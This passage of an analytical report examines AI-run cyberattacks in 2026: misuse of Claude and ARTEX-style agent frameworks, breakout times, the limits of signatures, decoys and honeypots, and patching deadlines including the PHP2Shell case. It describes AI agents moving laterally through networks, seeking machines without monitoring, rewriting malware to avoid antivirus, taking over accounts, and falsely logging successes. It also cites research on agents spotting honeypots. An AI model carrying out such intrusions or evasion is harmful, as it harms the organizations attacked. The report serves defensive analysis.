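Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They didn't multiply these parts because the score would then be zero whenever one was missing. If someone gets working malware from Claude and investigators find no victim, for instance, the case still deserves attention. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

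The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This could mean that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work. The change in their techniques also suggests this, since attempts to list the accounts on a victim's network became more common and requests to build tools became less so. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic also got better at detecting misuse during the year. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages don't describe all the accounts Anthropic banned, let alone all attackers.

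Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The difference is less informative than it looks because the score includes the model's contribution to the harm, so it tends to be higher when the model does the harmful part.

In the analysis, GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them by letting the agent connect those techniques into a whole operation. ATT&CK has no entry for that, so an analyst who only counted techniques would have missed what made the group dangerous.

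### Has AI made intruders faster once they are inside?

Breakout time, the best-known measure of an intruder's speed, is the time an attacker takes to move from a first foothold to other systems on the network. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. For 2024, CrowdStrike (2025) reported an average of 48 minutes and a fastest time of 51 seconds. Its earlier reports gave averages of 62 minutes for 2023 and 84 for 2022.

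So the average was already falling before AI agents could carry out intrusions. It fell 40% in 2025, compared with 23% and 26% in the two years before, and AI may have contributed to the steeper drop. But criminals can also speed up without AI. With a stolen administrator password, they can log in to the next machine at once, and an ordinary script can do this in 27 seconds.

The average can also fall without any intruder getting faster. Suppose three intruders need 10, 30 and 104 minutes to move on, for an average of 48. If better defenses stop the slowest one before he moves, he drops out of the statistics and the average falls to 20 minutes, so the improvement in defense looks like attackers speeding up.

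An AI-run attack can have a breakout time of more than two weeks and still leave a defender who notices its final stage less than an hour to stop it. In November, the security company Kaspersky described such a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke into a database server by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an AI-controlled program, which secured its access to the machine within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, the attackers took less than an hour to move to other machines, collect passwords and copy out a database.

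CrowdStrike is cautious about crediting AI with faster exploitation of new flaws. Its August 2026 report found that 88% of intrusions exploiting publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of release. But the company's researchers said these patterns began before attackers could use the most advanced models to find flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026).

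CrowdStrike was less careful in its annual report, where it writes that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025. That figure appears to count attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI made the attacks possible. A group that writes its phishing emails with a chatbot could count as AI-enabled even if it changed nothing else.

AI probably explains only a small part of the decline in breakout time through 2025. The 2026 average will be a better test of AI's effect because it will include the months when ARTEX spread.

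### What incident reports miss

Security companies mostly see what happens on their own customers' computers. CrowdStrike looks for intruders in data from those computers, and attackers know this. During the Vapor Panda campaign, the operator told the agents to find Windows machines that didn't have CrowdStrike's monitoring software. CrowdStrike learned of the instruction because it had recovered the transcripts. If the operator had been more careful, the company might not have known about the instruction or what happened on those machines. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to publicize the larger of two possible numbers.

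AI companies' information is also limited, but in a different way, because each company sees only the use of its own models. Anthropic's 832 accounts provide no direct evidence about the DeepSeek models that most ARTEX attackers prefer. The attacker in South Korea ran some sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, on models from two other companies, and Anthropic may have seen little or nothing of those sessions.

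Successful attacks that nobody noticed don't appear in any of these reports. The South Korean case became public partly because the attacker left those folders open, an exposure Censys dates to mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers. Many failed attacks also go unreported, so nobody can calculate a reliable success rate for AI-run attacks.

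The agents' own records are a new kind of evidence, but relying on them is risky because models sometimes record successes that didn't happen. Amazon therefore declined to treat the records it captured as proof of a breach. CrowdStrike's count of 140 could be too high if its "moderate confidence" cases rest partly on the agents' transcripts.

Often there are no records, and analysts have to infer from an intruder's behavior whether it was AI. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an intruder that broke into one of Amazon's decoys, tested the fake credentials it found there within ten seconds, and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent. An ordinary script could have been as fast, but a simple script wouldn't have made sense of tools that had no public documentation, or tried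 five ways of getting data out, changing its method after each failure. Such clues work only when the AI enters the commands itself, because an attacker who asks a model what to do and types the commands by hand looks like any other human intruder.

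## Do indicators and signatures still catch AI-run attacks?

Indicators and signatures can still catch AI-run attacks, but often too late. The ONCD official was right about the simplest indicators, because an AI agent can easily change a file or a server address between victims. But most known AI-run attacks have used familiar methods and tools, which leave traces that defenders can still recognize. Speed is the bigger problem, because an intrusion can be over within hours, before anyone has shared a trace of it.

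### Code that changes between victims

For decades, some malware has scrambled its own file for each victim, so each copy has a different hash. A language model can even rewrite the program's logic, which could also defeat a YARA rule that looks for a particular stretch of code.

An agent may not need a fixed set of exploits. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a campaign in which agents looked up techniques in public vulnerability databases and on GitHub during the attack. A defender who captured the agents' software wouldn't have found a ready-made list of exploits to write signatures for.

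The speed of attacks is another problem. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Canadian officials, like the FBI, have seen attackers gain privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Even a same-day signature, like the first one for WannaCry, could come too late for such a victim.

### Malware that consults a model

Some malware sends requests to a language model while it runs. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described one such program, LAMEHUG, and linked it to the Russian military hacking group APT28. LAMEHUG prompted an open Chinese model for Windows commands, then ran them to collect information about the computer and copy documents. Attackers tried it on real targets, but a programmer could easily have written the same commands in advance.

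PROMPTFLUX, which Google's threat analysts described in November 2025, is closer to what the ONCD official seemed to have in mind. It could use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus programs wouldn't recognize it, and its developer intended one version to do this every hour. But the malware was unfinished, and Google saw no sign that it could compromise a victim's device or network.

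Both programs had a weakness that ordinary malware lacks, because malware that uses a hosted model usually contains instructions for the model and a key to access it. In 2025, the security company SentinelOne found other such programs by searching files for these keys and instructions, so static patterns could detect even malware that could generate new code. The model's provider can also cancel a key it learns about.

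Attackers can avoid the key by running the model themselves, as the Toronto worm did. But a model that takes up many gigabytes is easier to notice than a short script. The Toronto experiment didn't test whether signatures would have caught the worm.

### Wrong signature or late signature?

A signature can miss an attack because the attacker has changed the feature it matches, or because the defender didn't have the signature yet. A defender can tell which by running the new signature on files and logs stored before it arrived. If it detects the earlier intrusion, it works but came too late. If it misses an intrusion confirmed by other evidence, it doesn't work. Faster sharing helps only with late signatures, while a signature that attackers can easily evade needs a better design.

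In the Vapor Panda campaign, the problem looks more like timing. All nine confirmed victims had the same backdoor, so one good signature might have detected it in every case. But CrowdStrike published its report 12 days after the group began using ARTEX, and by then indicators and signatures specific to the campaign were too late for many targets.

US agencies still use indicators. The FBI's November 13 warning includes indicators for ARTEX, according to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, though attackers had been using the framework since at least August. Indicators published after attacks begin can reveal intruders who are still inside a network. In October, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency published an advisory on Integrity Tech, a Chinese company they accuse of supporting hackers. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech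 Cyber Threat* reports that the agencies urged organizations to hunt for indicators of compromise.

### CISA's alert of November 30

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert published less than a month after the ONCD warning, supports part of the warning and complicates the rest. CISA reports that it has responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States in which these frameworks were used against civilian federal agencies; state, local, tribal and territorial governments; and critical infrastructure organizations. It lists ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as examples, and describes the frameworks as using "super intelligence (SI) agents," which here seems to mean ordinary AI agents.

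CISA wouldn't tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. Incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than in the previous year. That fits a rise in AI-run attacks, but the figures include breaches of every kind.

The most important point in the alert for judging the ONCD warning is that these frameworks "do not change" attackers' TTPs or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA says the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organizations and try more kinds of attack paths.

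CISA wants organizations to act at once to reduce their exposure by taking systems off the internet where possible and patching the riskiest flaws first. It also wants them to adopt login methods that resist phishing, limit each account to the access it needs, and divide networks so that an intruder can't reach the whole network from one machine.

To detect intruders, defenders should send their logs to a separate system that attackers can't easily tamper with. CISA recommends watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine sending it. Defenders should also rehearse their response to an AI-run attack, decide in advance who may isolate a system, and practice preserving evidence.

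All of this detection advice is about behavior. The alert contains no hashes, addresses or signatures, although it links to the FBI warning. CISA therefore seems to share the ONCD official's view that static indicators aren't enough, but it doesn't suggest that defenders drop them.

British officials also consider the methods familiar. Their National Cyber Security Centre has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited a new vulnerability, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the center thinks AI agents mostly go after easy openings, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

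CISA's claim is probably too absolute, however. Greig reports Amazon's allegation that Chinese hackers used Cairn to discover a zero-day while breaching several universities in Asia. One case doesn't overturn a pattern that two governments have seen in many incidents, but laboratory tests have shown that models can find many unknown flaws. CISA's claim describes attacks up to November 2026 well, but it is a much weaker guide to those of 2027.

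### Why familiar methods favor behavioral detection

Suppose the gang from the earlier example has an agent rewrite its mail-stealing program and rent a new server for each victim. The hash and address found at one company are then useless to the next. But every version of the program still has to read the mailboxes and send the mail out. A rule that raises an alarm when a mail server sends a lot of data to an address it has never contacted could catch them all. It would also work for the first victim, before anyone had a hash or address to share.

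Agents' speed can make them easier to detect. If a company set an alarm at 200 commands in an hour, a human intruder, who typically runs up to 40, would never trigger it, while ARTEX, at 1,500, would trigger it after eight minutes. But an attacker may already be using stolen credentials by then. MeriTalk reports research by the security company Elastic in which attackers did so an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

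Many agents also run ordinary hacking tools, some of which leave traces that defenders already know, such as a label in their web requests. Since ARTEX's code was public, defenders can run a copy and record its traces. Attackers can change these traces too, but someone who uses the framework because they lack technical skill may not bother.

### What behavioral detection costs

False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose a company has 10,000 logins a day, one of them by an intruder, and its detection system wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The staff get about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real one. At ten minutes per alarm, that is almost 17 hours of work a day. Stricter rules for raising an alarm would reduce the workload but might also miss the intruder.

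Behavioral detection also needs complete logs. The Integrity Tech advisory describes attackers hiding in devices at the edge of a network, which victims seldom monitor closely. Fastly cites a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that logging systems can slow down or fail when agents attack several sites within moments of each other. Defenders could then lose the record of the burst of activity that should expose an agent.

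The data may also be scattered. Elastic found that two-thirds of security teams lose a full day each week combining data from separate tools, but it sells software for this and benefits from the finding.

Whether an attack is caught depends heavily on the defender. *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* (Bennet, 2026) describes two exercises in which CISA's own hackers attacked infrastructure organizations that had asked to be tested. At the first organization, the hackers took over several workstations and gained greater privileges across the network without the security staff flagging them. At the second, the staff caught and isolated the initial intrusion attempt. The first organization would be unlikely to notice a careful AI agent either.

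Attackers who use valid accounts are especially hard to spot. In the campaign Tenable describes, agents guessed passwords based on employee identifiers, solved the picture puzzles meant to keep bots out, and took over 85 accounts. Many failed guesses look suspicious, but after a successful login the agent has the same rights as the employee. If it reads twenty messages during office hours, a rule sensitive enough to catch it would also flag much of the staff.

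### Fake passwords and fake servers

Decoys can avoid many of these false alarms, because employees have little reason to touch them. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends them against AI agents, which tend to act quickly rather than stealthily. It says the agents "will likely interact with honeypots, tarpits and tripwires," as quoted by Help Net Security. A honeypot is a fake system that records what intruders do. A tarpit delays them with slow or endless responses, and a tripwire, such as a fake password, raises an alarm when someone uses it.

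Amazon's decoys caught ARTEX agents in real attacks between October 3 and November 5, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. But nobody knows how many other agents avoided the decoys.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarizes the largest experiment, a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They gave 21 AI models written material, such as file listings and web traffic, that contained both real weaknesses and bait, and recorded what the models chose to attack. The models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study. When a model identified a target as a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked that target 73% of the time.

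The comparison with humans probably exaggerates how easily decoys fool the models. The models also marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for the humans, so they may have marked more of everything. And marking a line of text carries no risk, whereas touching a decoy in a live attack can end the operation.

Horizon3 found that decoys drew human testers away from real weaknesses but did not clearly divert AI models, which tended to go after both the decoys and the real weaknesses. These results don't support the claim by the company's chief executive, Snehal Antani, that well-placed decoys and a quick response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete," as reported in The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. They also cast doubt on the British advice that decoys can keep an agent away from real systems.

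Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested small models on a working mock service. In the first test, the service leaked a real key on a debugging page and had decoys elsewhere. The agent ignored the decoys, took the key and stole the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran a larger experiment with another model, which received directions to the debugging page:

| What the agent found on the debugging page | Sessions with stolen records | Sessions in which the defense cut the agent off |
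| --- | --- | --- |
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing, because the page was gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to prevent the theft. The fake key added no protection in this test, but it exposed the attacker, which closing the page alone did not. The test used very small models against a single simplified service, so the exact numbers matter less than the placement of the bait. Placement matters because an agent that already has a real way in has no reason to explore a decoy next to it.

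Another test by Ghifiardi revealed a new source of false alarms. An AI agent doing a legitimate task already had the correct key, but it found the decoy key, used that instead and lost its access. As companies deploy more of their own agents, they will no longer be able to assume that only an intruder would touch a decoy.

More elaborate decoys may be better at keeping attackers away from real systems. AgentSnare, for example, leads the attacking agent into a fake machine. Its developers found no real exploitation on 15 test tasks, even with three attempts at each, according to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026). The consultancy Booz Allen reports that its strongest combination of decoys and response controls cut AI attackers' success in two-hour tests by more than 95% compared with no decoys. Some of that reduction may have come from the response controls.

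Decoys can also produce better indicators. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake services that make an agent write something, such as a record of a proposed change, before it gets the credentials it is seeking. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include. The researchers used these differences, along with the model names that many agents gave when asked, to identify the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In 92% of tests, they also identified which of four frameworks was running the model, partly from how long it waited for a slow reply.

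A defender could use this to connect attacks that share no files or addresses. But many unrelated attackers use the same DeepSeek models and the same framework, so a match would be weak evidence that one group was behind both.

### Will agents become quieter?

Today's agents are noisy partly because noise has done their operators little harm. An agent running 1,500 commands an hour enters 4,500 in a three-hour intrusion. At the human pace of 40 an hour, the same work would take almost five days. That delay would be a serious problem for a criminal who wants to steal data before a new flaw gets patched, but many spies would gladly wait. An attacker can also run many slow intrusions at once, so each victim sees less activity while the total number of attacks stays high.

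Some attackers already combine speed with caution. Vapor Panda sought out unmonitored machines, and the attackers Kaspersky described waited two weeks.

An attacker could also undo much of the benefit of a common honeypot by adding a few lines to the agent's instructions. Pasquini and colleagues cite research in which an AI hacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them. A fake password stored where a real one would be should be harder to recognize. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that decoys will have to change as the frameworks do, according to Help Net Security.

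To hide, an agent has to slow down and also know what normal activity looks like on a network it has just entered. GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evasion than its predecessor, but that is only one comparison, and developers of attack frameworks could prioritize stealth, so it would be unwise to count on agents staying this conspicuous. But as long as agents have to slow down to hide, stealth also gives defenders more time. Defenders who don't read an alarm until morning will be too late to stop a three-hour intrusion, but they may still stop one that takes five days.

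## Can organizations patch and harden their systems fast enough?

Perhaps the old way of defending networks isn't outdated, and organizations have simply neglected it. ONCD director Sean Cairncross came close to saying this two months before the warning. He told the Billington summit that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" but has "dragged to the surface problems that have been latent in this space for decades" (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). Cairncross blamed years of too little money and attention for basic security. Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI official, said at the same summit that the solutions aren't new either.

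The basics include installing patches, closing old accounts and protecting logins. Unlike the indicators and signatures that the ONCD official described, these measures don't require someone to have been attacked first. Much of the 2026 evidence supports Cairncross and Bilnoski, but an organization that does all of this at the pace that was normal a few years ago can still be too late.

### How attackers got in

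Verizon's 2026 breach study, the largest of its kind, found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. The share that began with stolen or guessed credentials fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Part of that drop is due to reclassification, because Verizon moved "pretexting," in which an attacker talks someone into granting access, into its own category (Security Point Break, 2026).

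Mandiant's figures for 2025 are similar, with exploits at 32%, phishing at 11% and stolen credentials at 9%, according to SecurityWeek. Google Cloud, which owns Mandiant, attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "human and systemic failures" and doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

Other investigators see a different mix of entry routes. In Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026), phishing accounted for over half of the cases where investigators could tell how the attacker got in. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it was still the leading route in the third quarter. Each company investigates only its own clients' incidents, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much. But flaws, phishing and stolen passwords were all problems long before AI.

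Verizon's patching figures are better evidence of neglect than these shares, which include zero-days that nobody could have patched. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. The data end in October 2025, so the AI models that can write exploits by themselves had little to do with the slowdown.

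The drop in the share of flaws fixed may still not reflect neglect. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the number of catalog flaws to patch grew by nearly 50%. An organization that had 100 such flaws one year and fixed 38% of them would have had about 150 the next year and fixed 26%, or 39. This comparison is rough because the percentages cover very different organizations, but it suggests that they did about as much patching as before.

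### The same work in less time

In the third quarter of 2026, attackers took an average of three days after disclosure to start exploiting a serious flaw, and 71% of the exploitation that Rapid7 tracked began within a week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The figures cover 43 flaws that attackers exploited and exclude the many that nobody attacked. Thirty-four of the 43 required no login and no mistake by a user, which makes them well suited to automated attacks.

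Those three days compare with Verizon's figure of 43. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 43 days run until an organization has fixed the flaw on every affected machine. Many machines get the patch much sooner, but an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

The best reply to the neglect objection is that organizations now have less time to apply these familiar measures. They used to have weeks, and for the worst flaws they now have days. Patching everything within a month would have looked responsible in 2020, but in 2026 it would have been too late for most of the attacks Rapid7 tracked.

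Rapid7 attributes little of this to AI. Only 8% of the threat reporting it tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack, and Christiaan Beek, who heads its intelligence team, said the explosion in AI-driven discovery of flaws had not led to a similar explosion in exploitation. That conflicts somewhat with the Google analysts' finding that disclosed and exploited flaws were rising together. The 8% is also a share of published reports rather than attacks, and investigators often can't tell whether an intruder used AI. The three days still matter to anyone deciding how fast to patch, whatever caused them.

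### What BOD 26-04 requires

Federal patching deadlines used to average two to three weeks. On June 10, 2026, CISA issued a binding operational directive, BOD 26-04, that cuts the shortest standard deadline to three days. It replaces the 2019 directive on internet-facing systems and the 2021 directive that created the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, though the catalog continues. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites AI as a reason for the change, because attackers' use of it may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attack.

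Agencies rank each flaw by four yes-or-no questions. Can outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network? Is the flaw in the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities? Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to running the exploit? And does the exploit give the attacker total control of the software, or all the information on the system? CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE number, so an agency only has to work out whether its own machine is exposed.

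The four questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists them all, and they reduce to five deadlines:

| What applies to the flaw | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| All four factors, or three that include both known exploitation and total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Any other three factors | 3 days |
| Known exploitation, alone or with one other factor; or exposure together with either automation or total control | 14 days |
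| Exposure alone, automation alone, or automation with total control | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or none of the four | The next major upgrade or rebuild |

The mail-server flaw described earlier would have a three-day deadline even before anyone had exploited it, because the server is exposed, the attack is easy to automate, and it gives the attacker total control. This is an improvement on the 2021 directive, under which CISA normally couldn't set a deadline until attackers had used a flaw. Once attackers use the flaw and CISA lists it, the agency running the server also has to check whether someone has already broken in.

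If an agency takes its mail server off the public internet before CISA lists a flaw in it, the deadline for fixing the flaw goes from 3 days to 60. Disconnecting the server after the listing doesn't extend the deadline, because three factors still apply.

CISA also recommends that agencies decide within two hours of a listing whether to check for intruders, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. They should then save the machine's memory before patching, because switching the machine off erases it. A report on what any intruder did should be ready within 72 hours.

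AI may make CISA's assessments of flaws out of date. An AI agent that adapts to each network can automate attacks that used to need a person, so attacks on a flaw that CISA marked as hard to automate in June may be easy to automate by December. For an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine, changing that assessment shortens the deadline for fixing it from 14 days to 3.

### Is three days realistic?

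The new deadlines take effect on December 7, 2026, so as of December 5 nobody knows how many agencies can meet them. CISA examined the flaws at one large agency and found that 1% would need a patch within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The directive could therefore save work overall. But at that rate, an agency with 10,000 unpatched flaws would still have 100 that each need a patch within three days, and many of those may well arrive at the same time.

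Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, welcomed the clearer rules but was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Chris Butera, a senior official there, replied in effect that CISA had avoided a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the directive doesn't cover flaws for which no patch exists.

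The directive also focuses on machines at the edge of the network. CISA's reason is that attackers who are already inside mostly use valid passwords and weak settings, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). In the known AI-run attacks, too, agents often used credentials they had found or stolen to move further into networks, and patching does not remove passwords that administrators have left in files.

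### Why it takes weeks

Installing a patch can take minutes. Most of the delay comes before that, when staff have to find the affected machines, test the patch, get approval and schedule the restart.

Finding the machines that need a patch can be hard because a vulnerable program may be hidden inside another product. For example, PHP, a programming language used on the servers of about 70% of websites, comes bundled with many applications, so an organization can depend on it without having chosen it.

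Downtime is a serious obstacle to patching for the organizations that attackers hit most. The victims Cisco Talos saw most often in the second quarter were in health care, public administration and manufacturing, and it notes that all three have little tolerance for interruptions. A hospital can't restart the system that handles its lab results whenever a patch comes out.

Old software may have no ordinary patch. In October 2026, 73% of PHP installations on the internet ran versions that no longer received regular support, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Their owners would normally have to upgrade, which can break a website written for the old version. If the site's programmer left years ago, upgrading may take months.

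Staff and procedures slow down even organizations with modern equipment. The Cloud Security Alliance, as quoted by Help Net Security, concluded that the hardest gaps were organizational, such as approvals that need a person's signature and purchasing processes that can't bring in a new defense within two to four weeks. It drew on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whom had been through AI-run attacks.

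### Logins can take longer than patches

Stronger logins would stop many of the attacks that patches can't. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something besides a password, usually a code or a tap on a phone. But attackers get around the common kinds with a fake login page that passes the victim's password and code to the real site. They then keep the session token, the data that shows a user has already logged in. Cisco Talos found attackers abusing authentication in 65% of its cases in the second quarter, up from 35% in the first.

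Phishing-resistant MFA defeats fake login pages. A hardware key, for instance, works only with the web address it was registered with, so a lookalike site gets nothing it can pass on to the real one. This works however fast the attacker is and whether or not an AI wrote the phishing email, so it is a much better investment than training staff to spot bad grammar.

Organizations are also slow to fix login and permission weaknesses, especially at suppliers. In Verizon's data, only 23% of outside companies had fully fixed their MFA problems. The median fix for weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months, about five times as long as the median patch. These problems have no CVE number, no catalog entry and usually no deadline, which probably explains much of the difference.

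### Finding flaws is getting cheaper than fixing them

Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) counts 36,962 newly published flaws in the third quarter of 2026, or about 400 a day. No organization uses all the affected products, but each has to check which flaws affect its own systems. Even defenders who use AI responsibly add to this work, because each flaw they report needs a patch that organizations then have to install.

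Software makers are the first bottleneck. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how flaw reports have overwhelmed the people who handle them and forced some reporting programs to close, including the one run by cURL, a widely used data transfer tool. An AI can send a maintainer fifty reports overnight, and a volunteer with a day job may need an evening to handle each one.

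AI can also help with the repair. A typical system first produces an input that triggers the flaw, which it can use to test a fix. It then changes the code, rebuilds the program, and runs that input along with the project's ordinary tests. If the program still crashes or an ordinary test fails, the system tries another change. This works best for flaws with a clear symptom, such as a crash. If a program gives the wrong person permission to do something, it doesn't crash, so the system needs a description of the intended rules to detect the mistake.

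The best public test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final round in August 2025, the teams' systems searched real open-source programs for planted flaws without human help. DARPA reported that they found 54 of the planted flaws and correctly patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for real flaws.

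So the systems could repair most of what they found, even with models much weaker than those of late 2026. But a patch that passes a competition's tests still has to be added to a product. In OpenAI's October experiment with Linux, researchers still reviewed every patch before sending it to the maintainers, who then had to decide whether to accept it. After that, machine owners have to install it. AI has sped up writing patches far more than installing them.

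Programs that give defenders strong models have the same limitation. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic pledged up to $15 million in credits to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments find and fix flaws, with California and Texas among the first participants. It also reports that a White House official described CISA's access to the Mythos model as "imminent." These were promises of access rather than results. A count of the flaws found would show little about such a program's value without a count of the machines since fixed.

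### PHP2Shell, from discovery to repair

The PHP2Shell flaws illustrate how much gets lost between discovering a flaw and installing the fix. Calif, an AI security company, found them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as part of the Patch the Planet initiative, and researchers at Google-owned Wiz found them independently. The flaws let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. When PHP runs out of memory while handling a request, it jumps straight to its cleanup routine and leaves half-built data behind. The routine treats that data as complete, which lets an attacker run code on the server with a carefully prepared request.

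| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-August | Calif and Wiz find the flaws |
| October 17 | Amazon's decoys record the first attempts to exploit them |
| October 20 | Details leak, in part through a video that Calif published by accident |
| October 21 | The PHP Foundation releases patches, a day earlier than planned |
| October 26 | CISA adds the flaws to its catalog |
| October 29 | Deadline for federal agencies |

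The maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years. Tom's Hardware reports that they didn't see it as urgent at first, then debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. An AI could have written a patch in an afternoon, but someone would still have had to decide which extensions it was acceptable to break.

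About a week after the release, 11.2 million PHP services showed a fixed version and 32.5 million showed an unfixed one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). About a quarter of the services that reveal their version were therefore visibly patched. The true share is probably higher, because Linux distributions often add a fix without changing the version number. Another 60 million services don't reveal their version. Patching surged on October 22 and 23, then fell sharply.

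It seems that everyone who could patch quickly did so within two or three days, and the rest had no quick way to patch or didn't know they needed to. That is encouraging for the three-day federal deadline, but not for the internet as a whole. It also means that telling people to hurry has limited effect after the first weekend.

Even organizations that patched quickly may have been too late. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and later millions, according to ITPro's *‘I've not seen anything like this in a long, long time’*. Not every attempt succeeds, though, and on the day of the release the PHP Foundation's director said that the exploit examples in circulation were incomplete and didn't work, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit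 PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. Palo Alto Networks' researchers reported that attackers had breached a European government through the flaws, then withdrew the claim. By October 26, CISA had confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaws, but the number of victims is unknown.

The federal deadline of October 29 came three days after the listing but eight days after the patch. Under the rules that start on December 7, agencies might have had to patch exposed servers sooner, without waiting for the listing, if CISA had judged the attack easy to automate. CISA might not have done so, since an attacker needs to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server.

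### What haste can cost

The NSA and CISA also told anyone who couldn't patch immediately to take the affected systems offline, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*, and British officials gave similar advice. Dozens of UK government services went offline while staff installed the fix, and the French telecom company Orange suspended access to some of its websites. These shutdowns were deliberate and probably sensible, but users lost access just as they would have if an attacker had taken the services down.

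In November, several important systems failed within about a week, including the national air-traffic network, Microsoft services, banks and internal communications at the NSA. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story about Cairncross's departure, attributes outages across banks, airlines, federal agencies and tech companies to patches for AI-discovered flaws. Official statements support this explanation for the NSA outage, but not for the whole group.

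Part of the NSA's classified network was offline for at least three days. The agency first attributed the outage to scheduled maintenance. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton later tied it to emergency patching of PHP2Shell, according to AND Magazine, an opinion newsletter that quotes several officials on the outages. It's unclear whether the patch itself broke something or staff made a mistake installing it.

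The timing is interesting, because any date in November is at least 11 days after the patch came out. So even the NSA, which had told everyone else to patch immediately, seems to have been still at work on its own systems well after the deadline for civilian agencies. (That deadline didn't bind it, since CISA's directives exclude national security systems.)

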